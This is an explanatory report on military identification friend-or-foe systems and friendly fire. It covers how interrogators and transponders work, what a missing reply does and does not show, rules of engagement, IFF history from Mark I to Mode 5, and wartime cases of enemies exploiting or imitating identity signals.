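# Friendly fire and identity signals: lessons for automated engagement decisions

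## What is an identity signal, and what does a missing reply prove?

An identity signal is a message that an aircraft, ship, vehicle or computer program sends to identify itself. Armed forces rely on such signals most in air defence, where a crew may have only seconds to judge whether an object on a radar display belongs to its own side. The standard equipment is IFF, short for "identification friend or foe", which sends a radio question to an aircraft or ship and treats a correct reply as evidence that the craft is friendly.

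Radar created the need for identity signals. An ordinary radar shows an object's position and movement but little of its shape, so friendly and enemy aircraft can appear as identical blips. Many missiles can also reach aircraft that are far too distant for a person to identify by eye.

IFF exists to prevent friendly fire, or fratricide, which is a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces. *Who Goes There* (1993), an Office of Technology Assessment study for the US Congress, attributes 35 of the 148 American combat deaths in the 1991 Gulf War, or 24 percent, to friendly fire. Its chapter *Avoiding Fratricide* adds that the share looked so high partly because total American losses were so low, and partly because earlier wars had undercounted such deaths. In almost all of the incidents under review, somebody deliberately fired on a target they had misidentified, and very few incidents came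 from mechanical failure alone.

*Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz* (Pitas and Lang, 2026) reports that the US military provisionally blamed the loss of an F-16 fighter on another American aircraft. On 6 December 2026, two days after the loss, the Pentagon announced that it would use "incorrect targeting" instead of "friendly fire". *Pentagon Drops Term 'Friendly Fire' After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* (Frank, 2026) quotes the definition: "the engagement of U.S. or allied forces by friendly units". Neither term covers attacks on neutrals, such as a warship shooting down a civil airliner in error, though the misidentification may have happened in the same way.

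### Question and reply

IFF uses an interrogator, which sends a query, and a transponder on the other craft, which replies. According to *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets*, the next chapter of the 1993 study, the interrogator's antenna sits with the radar antenna and points the same way, so the query goes toward the object the radar has just detected. The transponder can be simpler because it broadcasts its reply in all directions. The interrogating equipment determines which aircraft replied by matching the reply to the direction of the radar beam.

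A radar system keeps a record, called a track, of each moving object. An identity is useful only once the system or an operator has attached it to the right track, and even a genuine reply can be attached to the wrong one.

Interrogators cost more than transponders, so not every craft carries both. In the early 1990s, American warships and radar aircraft routinely carried interrogators, but many interceptor fighters did not.

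Interrogation signals come in several standard types, called modes. Successive generations of equipment added new modes, and a modern military transponder can reply to most of them.

| Mode | Who uses it | What the reply conveys |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Military | The type of aircraft or its mission |
| 2 | Military | The particular aircraft or its unit |
| 3 (civil name: A) | Military and civil | A code that air traffic control assigns to the flight |
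| C | Military and civil | Altitude |
| S | Civil | A fixed individual address, with other flight data |
| 4 | Military, encrypted | That the craft holds the right codes |
| 5 | Military, encrypted | A newer and more secure form, which can include position |

Only the encrypted modes give direct evidence of whose side an aircraft is on. Any airliner can reply in Mode 3, and so can any country's military aircraft with an ordinary transponder. A Mode 3 reply helps a controller track a flight, but it is weak evidence that the aircraft is friendly. In Mode 4, the transponder does not reply to an interrogation without valid encryption, and the interrogator checks for a reply that only a holder of the current codes should be able to give. The reply's value as evidence depends entirely on friendly forces having those codes and enemies not having them.

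### What is it, and whose is it?

Classification determines what kind of object a track is, such as an aircraft or a missile, and identification determines whose it is. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, places both at the first stage of an engagement by the Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system. *Avoiding Fratricide* uses "classification" for both. In its example, a gunner sees a warm blob through a thermal sight. The blob may be a rock or a vehicle; a vehicle may have wheels or tracks; and a tracked vehicle may be a tank or a troop carrier. Even if the gunner is sure that it is a foreign-built tank, it may still belong to an ally.

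During the Cold War, identifying the type of a tank or aircraft usually showed which side it belonged to, because NATO forces had NATO weapons and Warsaw Pact forces had Warsaw Pact weapons. This no longer held by 1991, when Syria fought on the American side with the same Soviet tanks as Iraq, and Iraq flew some of the same French-made aircraft as France.

IFF is a form of cooperative identification, which depends on the other craft answering or reporting. Insignia painted on a wing are a simpler form. Non-cooperative identification uses what an observer can detect without the other side's help: the aircraft's shape, its speed and route, its radio and radar transmissions, or fine detail in its radar echo. The spinning fan blades of a jet engine leave a trace in the echo that is characteristic of the engine. But this trace identifies only the engine, and *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea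 Targets* points out that the civil Boeing 757 and the military C-17 transport can use the same one. The American armed services agreed that no single measurement would be enough to identify an enemy and that they would need to combine several.

Identifying an aircraft by its route has a similar weakness. If a surveillance aircraft watches a fighter take off from an enemy airfield, few people would dispute that it is an enemy. But the radar may lose the fighter behind a mountain, or fail to separate it from a friendly aircraft that passes close by. When a distinct echo reappears, the radar data alone cannot show which aircraft it is.

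Cooperative equipment is generally cheaper for each craft and works at longer range, because it is easier to get information from a target that cooperates. However, it becomes useful only when nearly every friendly craft in the area carries it, whereas non-cooperative sensors bring some benefit from the first one installed. Only non-cooperative sensors can give positive evidence of an enemy.

### What silence shows

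A correct reply in an encrypted mode is good evidence that a craft is friendly, but a missing reply shows only that the interrogator received none. *Avoiding Fratricide* calls question-and-answer systems "really just friend identifiers". They sort objects into friends and unknowns, and cannot identify enemies.

The reason lies in who produces each outcome. Friends with working equipment usually reply, and enemies without the codes should hardly ever manage it, so a reply separates the groups well. (It falls short of proof, because codes can leak and replies can land on the wrong track.) Enemies are silent too, but so are a good many others, and the causes are often dull ones:

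- The transponder has failed, or the craft never had one.
- The crew has switched it off. Experienced pilots told the Office of Technology Assessment that they did this over enemy territory in Vietnam, and others described doing it more recently near potentially hostile forces around the Mediterranean, because they feared that a reply would reveal where they were.
- The codes are missing, out of date or wrong. A mismatch at either end is enough, since a friendly transponder will not answer a question that it cannot validate.
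- The fault is in the interrogator. To the people who are asking, a defect in their own set can look just like silence from the aircraft.
- The craft is neutral. An airliner has no military codes to reply with, and a light aircraft may carry no transponder at all.

The weight a missing reply deserves therefore depends on the mix of aircraft in the area. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* considers wars in which the United States dominates the air, so that an unidentified aircraft picked at random is probably friendly. In such a war, a missing reply would probably not justify firing.

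How much a missing reply proves also depends on what else the crew knows. According to *Avoiding Fratricide*, an identification system that is right 90 percent of the time is adequate as a last check on top of existing procedures but would be disastrous in place of them. Crews avoid friendly fire mostly through ordinary knowledge of the situation. A tank commander in a rear assembly area sits among dozens of lethal vehicles and never thinks of shooting at them. Air forces get some of the same effect by reserving strips of airspace for missiles and keeping their own aircraft out, so that crews can treat anything that enters as hostile. Location then serves as the identity signal, so a friendly pilot who strays into one of these strips can be mistaken for an enemy.

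### The two errors and their costs

An identification system can make two kinds of error. False rejection means treating a friend as unidentified or hostile, and false acceptance means treating a hostile object as a friend.

| | Accepted as a friend | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Correct. The craft passes safely. | **False rejection.** The defenders may kill their own people or an ally's, with lasting damage to morale and to the alliance. |
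| **Foe** | **False acceptance.** An attacker gets through. The cost depends on what lies behind the defences. | Correct. The defenders may engage. |

Neutrals cannot give a correct military reply, so a question-and-answer system leaves them in the right-hand column of the table along with the enemy. Telling the two apart requires other information.

The rules of engagement, the orders that say when a unit may fire and who must approve, determine when an unidentified craft is treated as hostile. These rules differ because letting an attacker through does more harm in some settings than in others. A single attacker can put an aircraft carrier out of action for a long time, and the navy could lose the ship with all its aircraft and crew. In wartime, therefore, defenders assume that an aircraft approaching the carrier is hostile unless it shows that it is friendly, or at least not threatening.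 Fighters defending a wide area assume that an unknown aircraft may be friendly until they have positive evidence that it is hostile, because the next layer of defences has another chance at any intruder they let pass. Firing on a friend does the same harm in both settings. The carrier's defenders would therefore fire on an aircraft with a dead transponder that the fighters would let pass, even though the missing reply is the same in both cases.

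Ground troops tend toward the carrier's rule because they are defending their own lives. In a tank battle, the crew that shoots first has a substantial advantage. *Avoiding Fratricide* describes a general pattern in which people who feel safe wait until they are sure that a target is an enemy, while people who feel in immediate danger may fire unless they are highly confident that it is not. This fits records from US tank exercises, in which mistaken attacks became rarer as the range shortened and identification grew easier, but became very common again at the closest ranges because of stress and confusion.

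No set of engagement rules can eliminate both attacks on friendly forces and failures to engage the enemy. During the 1991 Gulf War, American commanders kept Patriot batteries on permanent hold against aircraft. The batteries shot down no friendly aircraft, although many flew into the Army's defended areas, but they also contributed essentially nothing to defence against enemy aircraft. Some critics alleged that overly strict identification requirements in the same war let an Iraqi fighter escape and later down a US jet. The Department of Defense was uncertain but thought a surface-to-air missile was the more likely cause. Regardless of what downed the jet, tighter precautions reduce losses to friendly fire but eventually increase losses to the enemy, so total losses are lowest at an intermediate level of precaution.

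### One engagement, from radar to launch

Suppose a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder is flying toward a Patriot battery. The radar detects an echo, and the system opens a track. The software then classifies the track from the radar data. If it mistakes the aircraft for a missile, every later step relies on that error, and the aircraft's identity may never be properly checked.

Next, the interrogator sends an identity query. The system attaches any reply to the track, but in this case it records none. People can add information the equipment lacks, such as a report from higher command that a friendly flight is returning along this route. In the early 1990s, Patriot batteries could not positively identify enemy aircraft on their own and relied on higher command to do so. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* warned that in a large battle the data networks could become saturated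 and the information could arrive late.

The crew and the system then use identity a second time, when they apply the rules of engagement to decide whether the track is hostile and a valid target. If the rules treat unknowns as hostile until proven friendly, the missing reply counts against the aircraft. Correct information at any of these steps could still save the aircraft. In one computer simulation of land combat, giving the forces either perfect knowledge of the tactical situation or perfect IFF was enough to eliminate friendly fire.

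The last step, firing, depends on the mode the crew has set. In semi-automatic mode the weapon fires only if a person approves, so if the operator is unsure about the track or distracted and does nothing, the weapon does not fire. In automatic mode the weapon fires unless a person stops it, so doing nothing amounts to consent, and the system launches a missile at an aircraft that became a target by not replying. Someone can still abort the missile in flight if they realise the mistake in the seconds available.

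Automatic mode exists because intercepting a ballistic missile is too complex and too fast for a person to approve each step. Hawley thought the mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft, which fly in more cluttered and ambiguous airspace, and found that it left operators few points where they could influence the system's engagement logic.

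## How have militaries tried to make aircraft identify themselves reliably?

On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war on Germany, Royal Air Force (RAF) Spitfires shot down two RAF Hurricanes over eastern England and killed one of the pilots. No German aircraft were there. The incident is known as the Battle of Barking Creek. By the usual account, fighters took off from several airfields after a false alarm, and ground controllers then mistook the radar echoes of some of them for a raid.

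The fighters carried no IFF. Working sets might have kept the controllers from sending the Spitfires toward the Hurricanes, but this is doubtful because the coastal radar stations faced the sea and could not follow aircraft well over land. IFF would not have helped the Spitfire pilots, who fired on aircraft they could see and had no equipment to query them.

Air forces have painted national insignia on their aircraft since the First World War, but paint is little use at night, in cloud or at long range. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* describes British speculation in 1928 about sirens, whistles and "singing" wires that people on the ground could hear when they could not see the aircraft. Radar later allowed engineers to identify aircraft by altering their echoes. In 1937 the British ran a wire along the fuselage of a few test aircraft and used a switch to change its effective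 length in a regular pattern, which made the echo swell and shrink on the radar display. This worked well for single aircraft, but in a formation one switch might have opened just as another closed, jumbling the pattern the operator saw. The US Navy tried a similar device in 1939, with rods turning on a pole above a destroyer, but an enemy could easily have copied it.

Both devices only reflected the radar's energy. The next step was a radio set that received the radar pulse and transmitted a stronger one back.

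### Mark I to Mark III: keeping up with new radars

The British Mark I, which appeared in 1939, enlarged a friendly aircraft's blip on the displays of Chain Home, Britain's line of coastal radar stations. It needed constant attention from the pilot. If he set the sensitivity too low, the device did not reply, and if he set it too high, it broadcast noise that interfered with radar over a wide area. He also had to retune it, using a card in the cockpit, as he flew from one station's area to the next. Pilots often forgot, and by one estimate the stations received a usable reply only about half the time. An ordinary echo was therefore very weak evidence of an enemy. According to *IFF and Radar Beacons*, a chapter of a British service manual, Mark I was purely experimental and only about 50 were made.

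During the Battle of Britain in 1940, the RAF relied on a stopgap nicknamed pip-squeak. A fighter's ordinary radio sent a tone for 14 seconds of every minute, and several ground stations took bearings on it to work out the fighter's position. The method needed a large staff, and the tone kept interrupting pilots' conversations with their controllers.

Mark II, which the RAF fitted widely from the end of 1940, no longer needed adjustment in flight. It regulated its own sensitivity, and a motor swept its tuning through three bands of radar frequencies. Radar operators saw the aircraft's echo grow larger for an instant every six or twelve seconds, depending on the band. The set could vary its replies in six patterns, but the RAF used only one of them in service and reserved another for distress, so a reply showed that an aircraft was friendly but not which one it was.

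Mark II had to cover the frequency of every radar that might detect the aircraft, and the number of radars kept growing. When new ground stations for directing night fighters came into use in late 1940, engineers designed a version called II G to work with them. Another version, II N, served certain naval radars. *IFF and Radar Beacons* says the stream of new types "showed every sign of continuing indefinitely". An aircraft with a working Mark II could go unidentified because its version did not match the radar that detected it.

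By 1941, identification clearly needed its own frequency band. In Mark III, a separate interrogator, instead of the radar, triggered the aircraft's reply. Each radar station that needed to identify aircraft received one of these small radio sets, which sent its query at the same moment as the radar pulse. All interrogators and airborne sets worked in one band, so any radar with an interrogator could query any equipped aircraft. The interrogator's power was too low for ordinary echoes to register on its display, so only the IFF replies appeared. The airborne set became simpler, but ships and ground stations needed a second transmitter and receiver.

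The American, British and Canadian air forces made Mark III their standard set, but the changeover was slow. During the Allied landings in Italy in September 1943, the British cruiser HMS *Delhi* reported that over about a month it had met aircraft with Mark I, Mark II, II G, II N and Mark III, along with many friendly aircraft that showed no IFF. Mark III also replied to any query in its band, including one from an enemy.

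### Mark X: which friend is it?

The US Naval Research Laboratory designed Mark IV, the first system to use different frequencies for the query and the reply. When both used the same frequency, one aircraft's reply could trigger the transponders of nearby aircraft. Mark IV never came into wide use. Its successor, Mark V, was unfinished when the Second World War ended, but civil and military transponders still use its pair of frequencies.

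The next system, Mark X, entered service in the early 1950s. At first, every friendly aircraft still gave much the same reply, so a controller with a dozen of them on the display could not easily tell which one was short of fuel or which one was the returning patrol. The Selective Identification Feature, added later, gave aircraft distinct codes, eventually as many as 4,096. Crews then had to set the code their controllers expected, and a wrong setting could give a friendly aircraft another aircraft's identity.

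Governments released the Mark X system for civil use in 1953. Civil adoption sped up after two airliners collided over New York on 16 December 1960, killing the 128 people aboard and others on the ground. Airliners began using the military's Mode 3, and engineers later added Mode C.

Military identification has depended on civil aviation's choices ever since. In the busiest air corridors, dozens of radars can query the same aircraft. Civil authorities responded with Mode S, which lets a radar address one aircraft at a time. The Defense Science Board (1996), a panel of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reported that civil and military users were still competing for the limited capacity of the shared frequencies. But it also saw a large benefit in civilian transponders, which it counted at some 183,000, against about 14,500 military ones. It remarked that this was the only case in which neutrals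 had paid for the means to identify themselves to armed forces.

Mark X had no way to test who was asking, so its transponders answered enemies as readily as friends.

### Mark XII: encrypted queries and replies

The United States began work on an encrypted mode in 1954, which led to Mark XII, the system American forces adopted over the following two decades. Mark XII kept the older modes and added the encrypted Mode 4. Every interrogator and transponder in a coalition had to hold the current codes, so reliable identification now depended on supply and administration as well as electronics.

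NATO allies were slow to adopt Mark XII. In *Aircraft Identification Programs* (1985), the US General Accounting Office told Congress that Mark XII was the only secure identification system available and that NATO had not fully accepted it. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Acquisition of the Mark XV Identification Friend-or-Foe System* (1990) described Mark XII as vulnerable to jamming and exploitation, and as not interoperable among NATO members. An allied pilot could therefore fly in the same battle as the Americans and be unable to answer their most secure query.

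GAO's *Critical Considerations in Developing Improved Capability To Identify Aircraft* (1982) found that American forces could not make full use of expensive beyond-visual-range missiles, because pilots often had to fly close enough to identify a target by eye. GAO's *Aircraft Identification* (1986) reported little progress on new systems since the mid-1970s. It also found that American units in Europe were not making good use of the Mark XII equipment they already had, a problem that no new design would have fixed.

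There is little evidence on how often Mode 4 worked. The Defense Science Board heard that it did not function very well, but accounts conflicted on how severe the problems were and what caused them. Its task force thought that Mark XII could be a reliable source of identification in most situations, but it gave no reply rate and called for thorough bench and field testing. By then, after the 1994 shootdown of two American helicopters over Iraq, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had ordered the services to use the system fully and monitor its performance.

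Doubts about Mode 4 persisted into the 2000s. In its *MTTP for Combat Identification in a Joint Integrated Air Defense System (IFF)* (2002), the Air Land Sea Application Center, which writes shared procedures for the American services, called Mode 4 the primary means of identifying friendly craft but told commanders to prepare for "an abnormal Mark XII Mode 4 operating environment". It suggested responses such as changing the rules of engagement, relying more on data links, redrawing the zones in which weapons may fire, and watching more closely how returning aircraft approach. Three years later, another Defense Science Board task force criticised Mode 4's performance in the 2003 Iraq war.

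### Mark XV: a replacement too expensive to install everywhere

The Pentagon had planned to replace Mark XII with Mark XV, which would have had better encryption and much stronger resistance to jamming. NATO members spent years disagreeing about its frequency. Germany favoured a higher band with less traffic and a shorter range, which suited crowded European airspace but not American operations around the world. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General, the allies settled the disagreement only in early 1990.

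By then, cost had become the bigger problem. The programme was estimated at $4.4 billion in February 1989, and the American services had not agreed on how many sets they needed. The Army's estimate of how many transponders it needed rose from 649 in December 1988 to 5,907 in October 1989, then fell to 4,170 in January 1990. The Army later told the auditors that it needed 535. The estimated life-cycle cost of 5,907 transponders was $2.7 billion, or about $457,000 each.

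The Pentagon stopped funding the American programme in December 1989, restored the funding in March 1990 and cancelled the programme that December. *Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* attributes the cancellation to growing technical complexity as well as cost. Forecasters expected the services to need at least 17,000 sets, and the price would have kept the services from equipping every craft. Much of the expense came from the jamming resistance, which designers had specified with the Soviet Union in mind. Experts who spoke to the Office of Technology Assessment thought that the end of the Soviet threat had reduced the need for jamming resistance more than the need for secure codes.

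### What the 1996 study recommended

After the Mark XV program ended, the Pentagon asked the Defense Science Board whether the military's many separate identification projects formed a sensible plan. The Board's task force concluded that there was "no crisis in combat ID calling for extraordinary action". It regarded friendly fire as a lasting safety problem that gets funding after an accident and loses it as memories fade.

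Its account of the 1991 Gulf War shows how firing rules can create demand for equipment. Before an American fighter could fire on an aircraft beyond visual range, the rules required no friendly IFF reply, positive evidence that the aircraft was hostile, and agreement from another source, such as a radar aircraft. Friendly fire brought down no coalition aircraft. But the F-18 lacked the equipment to meet these conditions, which kept it out of such engagements. The task force thought this experience might have driven the largest single investment then under way, a plan to fit 450 F-18s with interrogators for more than $200 million.

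The war was an easy test for ground-based air defences because few Iraqi aircraft flew and the Patriot batteries stayed on hold. But in exercises in the early 1990s, fighters and missile batteries operated in the same airspace, and simulated losses to friendly fire exceeded 30 percent in some cases. The task force attributed these rates to forces attempting a very complex arrangement without enough practice, and did not treat them as a forecast of losses in war.

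Its main advice was to treat identification as several layers of evidence and to spend unevenly. The most effective shooters and the most valuable friendly targets should get the best equipment, while a few large platforms, such as radar aircraft, should carry the costliest sensors and pass their findings to everyone else. The task force opposed any major change to existing budgets. It recommended putting the joint planning office and the joint test team under one general or admiral, creating a temporary group to prepare upcoming purchasing decisions, and adding $25 million a year, mainly for tests and analysis. If more money became available, it wanted priority for four kinds of work:

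- finding out what was wrong with Mark XII and planning gradual upgrades compatible with NATO
- testing a "don't shoot me" reply over a secure data network that many aircraft were due to carry
- expanding research on non-cooperative identification
- testing ways to identify ground vehicles, including at least 100 sets of a new query-and-reply system.

Training came first, as a quick remedy. The task force heard that identification in ground combat had improved significantly after the Army's National Training Center gave it more attention in exercises.

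The advice to spend unevenly has a weakness, which the task force partly acknowledged. GAO's *Combat Identification Systems* (1995) had just criticised Army and Navy projects that could cost more than $4 billion for failing to consider how the systems would fit together. It also pointed out that the systems could identify only friends with compatible equipment. Sharing information over a network helps only if someone on the network has identified the aircraft correctly.

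### Mark XIIA and Mode 5

In January 1995 the four American services told the Pentagon that they saw no operational need for a new encrypted signal. They preferred small improvements to Mark XII over a programme that might cost $3.5 billion and bring only a marginal gain in combat. In June the Pentagon nevertheless asked the Navy to lead work with the allies on a better signal. That work produced Mark XIIA, whose main addition is Mode 5.

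Mode 5 addresses several failures of Mode 4. Its encryption is stronger, and its transponders vary the timing of their replies, so replies from two aircraft flying close together are less likely to overlap and confuse the display. Mode 5 also has a "lethal interrogation", a last query before firing that can obtain a reply even when the other crew has left its transponder on standby. This feature cannot help an aircraft whose transponder is broken or lacks the right codes.

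The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has published much of the test record. Joint trials began in October 2004 and, according to DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, exposed a problem with false targets, which are replies that appear on the display where there is no aircraft. Certification of the encryption equipment was also late because reviewers considered the basic reply vulnerable to spoofing. The National Security Agency and NATO had approved a remedy, but nobody had yet tested it.

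Management caused as much trouble as engineering. Each American service developed or bought its own equipment on its own schedule, although the sets were meant to work together. The Navy approved initial production in 2006 after only a limited assessment. DOT&E warned that the Pentagon had "no coherent acquisition or test strategy for Mode 5" and that equipment from so many programmes and manufacturers might not interoperate, and so might not prevent friendly fire.

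The Navy planned a full operational test with all four services for July 2009. The Air Force then said its Mode 5 F-15s would not be ready in a representative form. DOT&E ruled that a test without the four planned F-15s could not establish whether the system was effective, and the Navy ran the event as a less demanding assessment. The Navy's own components later met their performance thresholds, and DOT&E recorded approval for full-rate production in July 2012.

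The most informative published test took place in June 2013, when American and allied forces spent two weeks testing equipment from several manufacturers off the US East Coast. They flew 272 of 294 planned sorties, or about 93 percent, but that figure does not measure how often the equipment identified aircraft correctly. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF* lists sets that worked together on F-15 and F-16 fighters, several helicopters, Navy patrol and radar aircraft, and an Army air-defence radar.

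Patriot and Aegis, the air-defence system on many American warships, did less well. Both had problems interrogating other craft, which DOT&E described only in a classified assessment, and both needed to improve their use of the lethal interrogation. Aegis could not join the exercise on time because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. Some command systems also could not pass Mode 5 identities directly over Link 16, the military data network, because the services had adopted different versions of the message standard. One unit could therefore correctly identify a friend but have no direct way to tell another unit that was about to fire.

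DOT&E judged that the 2013 event had helped resolve its earlier concern about the lack of realistic joint testing. But Patriot and Aegis, which can destroy aircraft at long range, still needed another test. DOT&E reported a requirement for initial use in 2014 and full capability by fiscal year 2020, about 25 years after the Pentagon had asked for the new signal.

Allied forces have pursued Mode 5 through national programmes built to a common NATO standard. Laboratory tests in 2005 included sets for the Italian Air Force. Airforce Technology's *Identification Friend or Foe* reports that Raytheon UK and Thales UK ran successful over-the-air trials in Britain in December 2012. Such trials show that equipment from different makers can communicate, but not how many aircraft carry it. A partly equipped coalition faces the same difficulty as HMS *Delhi* did in 1943. New sets can also use Mode 4,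 which eases the transition only while both sides still hold valid Mode 4 codes.

### Small drones

In 1996, the Defense Science Board found that every crewed American military aircraft carried a transponder, but many small drones carry none. A drone that costs a few hundred or a few thousand dollars can be cheaper than any encrypted transponder, and it has little weight or battery power to spare. Mode 5 equipment has shrunk, and Airforce Technology describes an encryption unit that is smaller and lighter and uses less power than its Mode 4 predecessor. But a cost that makers of fighters and large drones can afford makes no sense on an aircraft built for a single flight.

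Putting encrypted transponders on small drones creates further problems. Armies expect to lose these drones, often over enemy territory, and would lose the sensitive equipment with them. Thousands more transponders would also add traffic to frequencies that civil and military aircraft already share.

The Board's principle of spending unevenly would make most small drones a low priority, since they are expendable. Its suggestion of a removable kit for ground vehicles, fitted only when a unit expects to operate near friendly weapons, may suit drones better. Position reporting is another option, since many drones already send their location to an operator, whose unit could forward it to nearby air defences. That avoids a separate transponder, but it requires a connection between two units that may use different networks, and the report must arrive within seconds to be useful for a moving target.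 Jamming can also cut the drone's link or corrupt its satellite navigation, leaving the defenders with an old or false position.

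## Can an enemy exploit or imitate a friend's identity signal?

Yes, and forces on both sides of the Second World War exploited each other's signals. An enemy can imitate a friend's reply, locate a friend by its replies, or capture genuine equipment. It can also pass as a friend without sending anything, by staying close to aircraft that do reply. Encryption protects strongly against imitation and partially against location and capture, but it does not protect against an enemy that follows friendly aircraft home.

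### Following a friend home

*General IFF Principles*, a wartime US Navy training text, describes German bombers that followed British squadrons back across the Channel, and sometimes flew among them, without the British pilots noticing. Radar operators expected returning aircraft and could not tell the German blips from the British ones, so the first warning was the explosion of bombs. The text adds that British engineers responded by inventing IFF in a single week. That cannot be right, since IFF Mark I dates from 1939, and the details of the raids may be no more reliable.

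IFF did not end the practice. The U.S. Navy's *Anti-Suicide Action Summary* (1945), a review of Japanese suicide attacks on ships, reported that attackers frequently trailed "in the shadow of the IFF" of American planes returning to base. The replies were genuine but came from the planes in front. The review also quotes a Japanese manual that recommended formations and manoeuvres resembling those of American carrier aircraft, which would also mislead anyone identifying planes by their behaviour.

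Another Navy text of the period, *Recognition*, warned radar operators against a false sense of security when they saw many friendly replies from one group. Mark III made the problem worse because it showed a reply's distance but gave little indication of its direction, so an enemy at the same distance as a friend could appear to have answered. *Recognition* concluded that Mark III had no reliable value in a melee. To find intruders without depending on the signal, the American carrier force stationed destroyers well away from the carriers and had returning aircraft circle the destroyers while fighters looked for strangers in the group.

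### Tower 22

A drone attack on 28 January 2024 at first seemed to follow the same pattern. The drone struck Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan near the borders with Syria and Iraq, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. The next day, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) cited two anonymous US officials who said that troops at the base might have confused the drone with an American one returning at the same time, and that nobody had therefore tried to shoot it down. In early February, The Intercept (2024) instead reported a preliminary finding that the drone had never been detected, probably because it flew too low for the radar.

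The Army's full investigation does not fit either account well. The Washington Post (2025) obtained the report and reconstructed the last minutes before the explosion. At 5:30 a.m. the watch team was following an American drone as it finished a surveillance flight. A minute later, an unknown object appeared on radar, approaching from the south. The team and a powerful surveillance camera kept tracking the American drone as it came in to land. The explosion occurred at about 5:35.

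Investigators blamed a "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". The radar had therefore detected something, but the published findings do not show that anyone identified it as friendly. Members of the team said they had not seen the drone on their displays. They described two objects they had taken for birds or judged too far away to matter. The American drone may mainly have distracted them, and investigators considered it possible that the attackers had timed the strike for that moment.

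Tower 22 is therefore weak evidence of false acceptance. The team seems never to have decided whose drone it was, and a perfect identity signal from the American drone would have helped only if someone had then asked about the other object. The first reports could still be partly right, because the Army withheld more than half of the 4,500-page report and redacted much of the rest.

Other failures would have mattered even with correct identification. About 90 minutes before the strike, the base received a warning that militias were discussing an attack. Its drills were inadequate, and the night crew was exhausted and unsure of its authority. The base's radars could not classify an object as a drone. Four months earlier, the Army's Middle East command had refused the base a system that could shoot drones down, leaving it with only electronic defences. The crew might not have stopped the drone,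 but it had about four minutes to tell people to take cover.

### Imitated replies and captured equipment

The evidence that enemies forged IFF replies in the Second World War is weaker. The U.S. Navy recorded only that American forces had "suspected" Japanese aircraft of using a similar code in several instances. Dunn's *IFF Identification Friend or Foe in Australia During WWII* (2016), an amateur history that draws on wartime documents, mentions an American report of false IFF during attacks on a naval task group in the Philippines and at Biak, off New Guinea, on 31 May 1944. Such suspicions were hard to settle because a friendly reply near a hostile aircraft might have been forged, or might have come from a captured set or a real friend at the same distance.

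An enemy who captures a set can use it to send genuine replies for as long as its codes remain valid. The Allies fitted many sets with explosive charges that the crew could fire and that also went off in a crash. The charges caused problems. Dunn describes an Australian corporal who was fined two pounds for blowing up a set while testing its crash switch, and radio mechanics who found a live detonator in a surplus set in 1948. Crews also had to disable the equipment just before landing, in case a hard touchdown set off the charge.

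An enemy can also capture a whole aircraft. *Japanese Use of U.S. Planes* (U.S. War Department, January 1943) reported "some evidence" that Japan was flying captured American aircraft in American markings for reconnaissance. On two occasions, a U.S. Navy PBY flying boat that nobody could account for had stayed at the edge of an American task force for much of the day. A carrier's air officer suspected that the Japanese had captured it, but the ships could not check this from the painted insignia.

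### Using replies to find the sender

In the best-documented wartime case, British crews exploited a German identity signal without imitating it. Germany's Erstling transponder, in use from 1941, replied with a code that changed daily, but it could not verify that the signal triggering it was German. In 1944, British Mosquito fighters began carrying a device called Perfectos, which triggered these replies and showed the crew where German night fighters were.

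German losses rose, and crews received orders to leave their transponders off until they approached their own bases, because the British had made the signal dangerous to use. Tired crews sometimes forgot to switch them back on, and German anti-aircraft gunners shot down a number of their aircraft, so false rejection added to the losses.

American forces later triggered North Vietnamese transponders in a similar way. Unlike silence, a reply from the enemy's own identification system is positive evidence of an enemy.

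The Allies had the same weakness. According to Dunn, Japanese signals constantly triggered the IFF of Allied aircraft flying to Davao in the Philippines on 18 September 1944, which gave the defenders better warning than their radar did. Crews were leaving their IFF on until about ten minutes from the target. Switching it off earlier would have concealed them, but an artillery report found that half of the returning aircraft in the Southwest Pacific did not switch it back on. Gunners who treated a missing IFF reply as hostile would have mistaken those aircraft for enemies.

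*Recognition* shows how guarding against one of the two dangers could increase the other. It classed an aircraft that failed to give a proper reply as unidentified "and hence presumably an enemy", but reminded operators that a friend's transponder might be broken or switched off. It told commanders to weigh the benefit of identification against the risk of detection, and added that pilots normally could not be sure whether their own transponder was working.

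*Avoiding Fratricide of Air and Sea Targets* counts switching off as a form of "denial", alongside jamming, because both deprive a force of its identification system. Some pilots interviewed for it feared that even friendly queries would give them away. An enemy can therefore benefit without a device like Perfectos, as long as crews believe one exists. Better equipment can reduce the danger, but crews also need to agree where to switch off and on again, and the gunners below need to know those places.

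### What encryption proves

If the encryption in a system such as Mode 4 is sound, a forger without the current key has almost no chance of producing the right reply. Changing the keys regularly limits how long stolen ones remain useful.

A valid reply shows only that equipment holding the right key has answered, not who is aboard or what they intend. In September 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko defected to Japan in a MiG-25 fighter. If a Soviet station had queried him on the way, a correct reply would have been genuine but would not have revealed where he was going. Likewise, a genuine reply from an aircraft captured with its keys still loaded would not reveal that an enemy now controlled it.

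| Enemy method | What encryption does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating a reply | Makes forgery very difficult | Stolen keys and design flaws |
| Using replies to locate a friend | Stops the transponder answering invalid queries | Every reply is still a radio transmission that others may detect |
| Capturing equipment | Limits use to the life of the keys | The owners may not know about the loss in time |
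| Staying close to a friend | Nothing | The defenders must notice the extra aircraft |

Stronger security can also lead defenders to reject more friends, because a friend with an old or missing key gives no reply. Erstling's daily codes made it more secure in theory than the Allied Mark III, but the system was so complicated that it often failed, and German gunners came to distrust it. A stolen key is also more dangerous to defenders who act on a reply alone than to those who check it against the aircraft's route, the flight plan and the number of aircraft they expect.

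### False positions at sea and in the air

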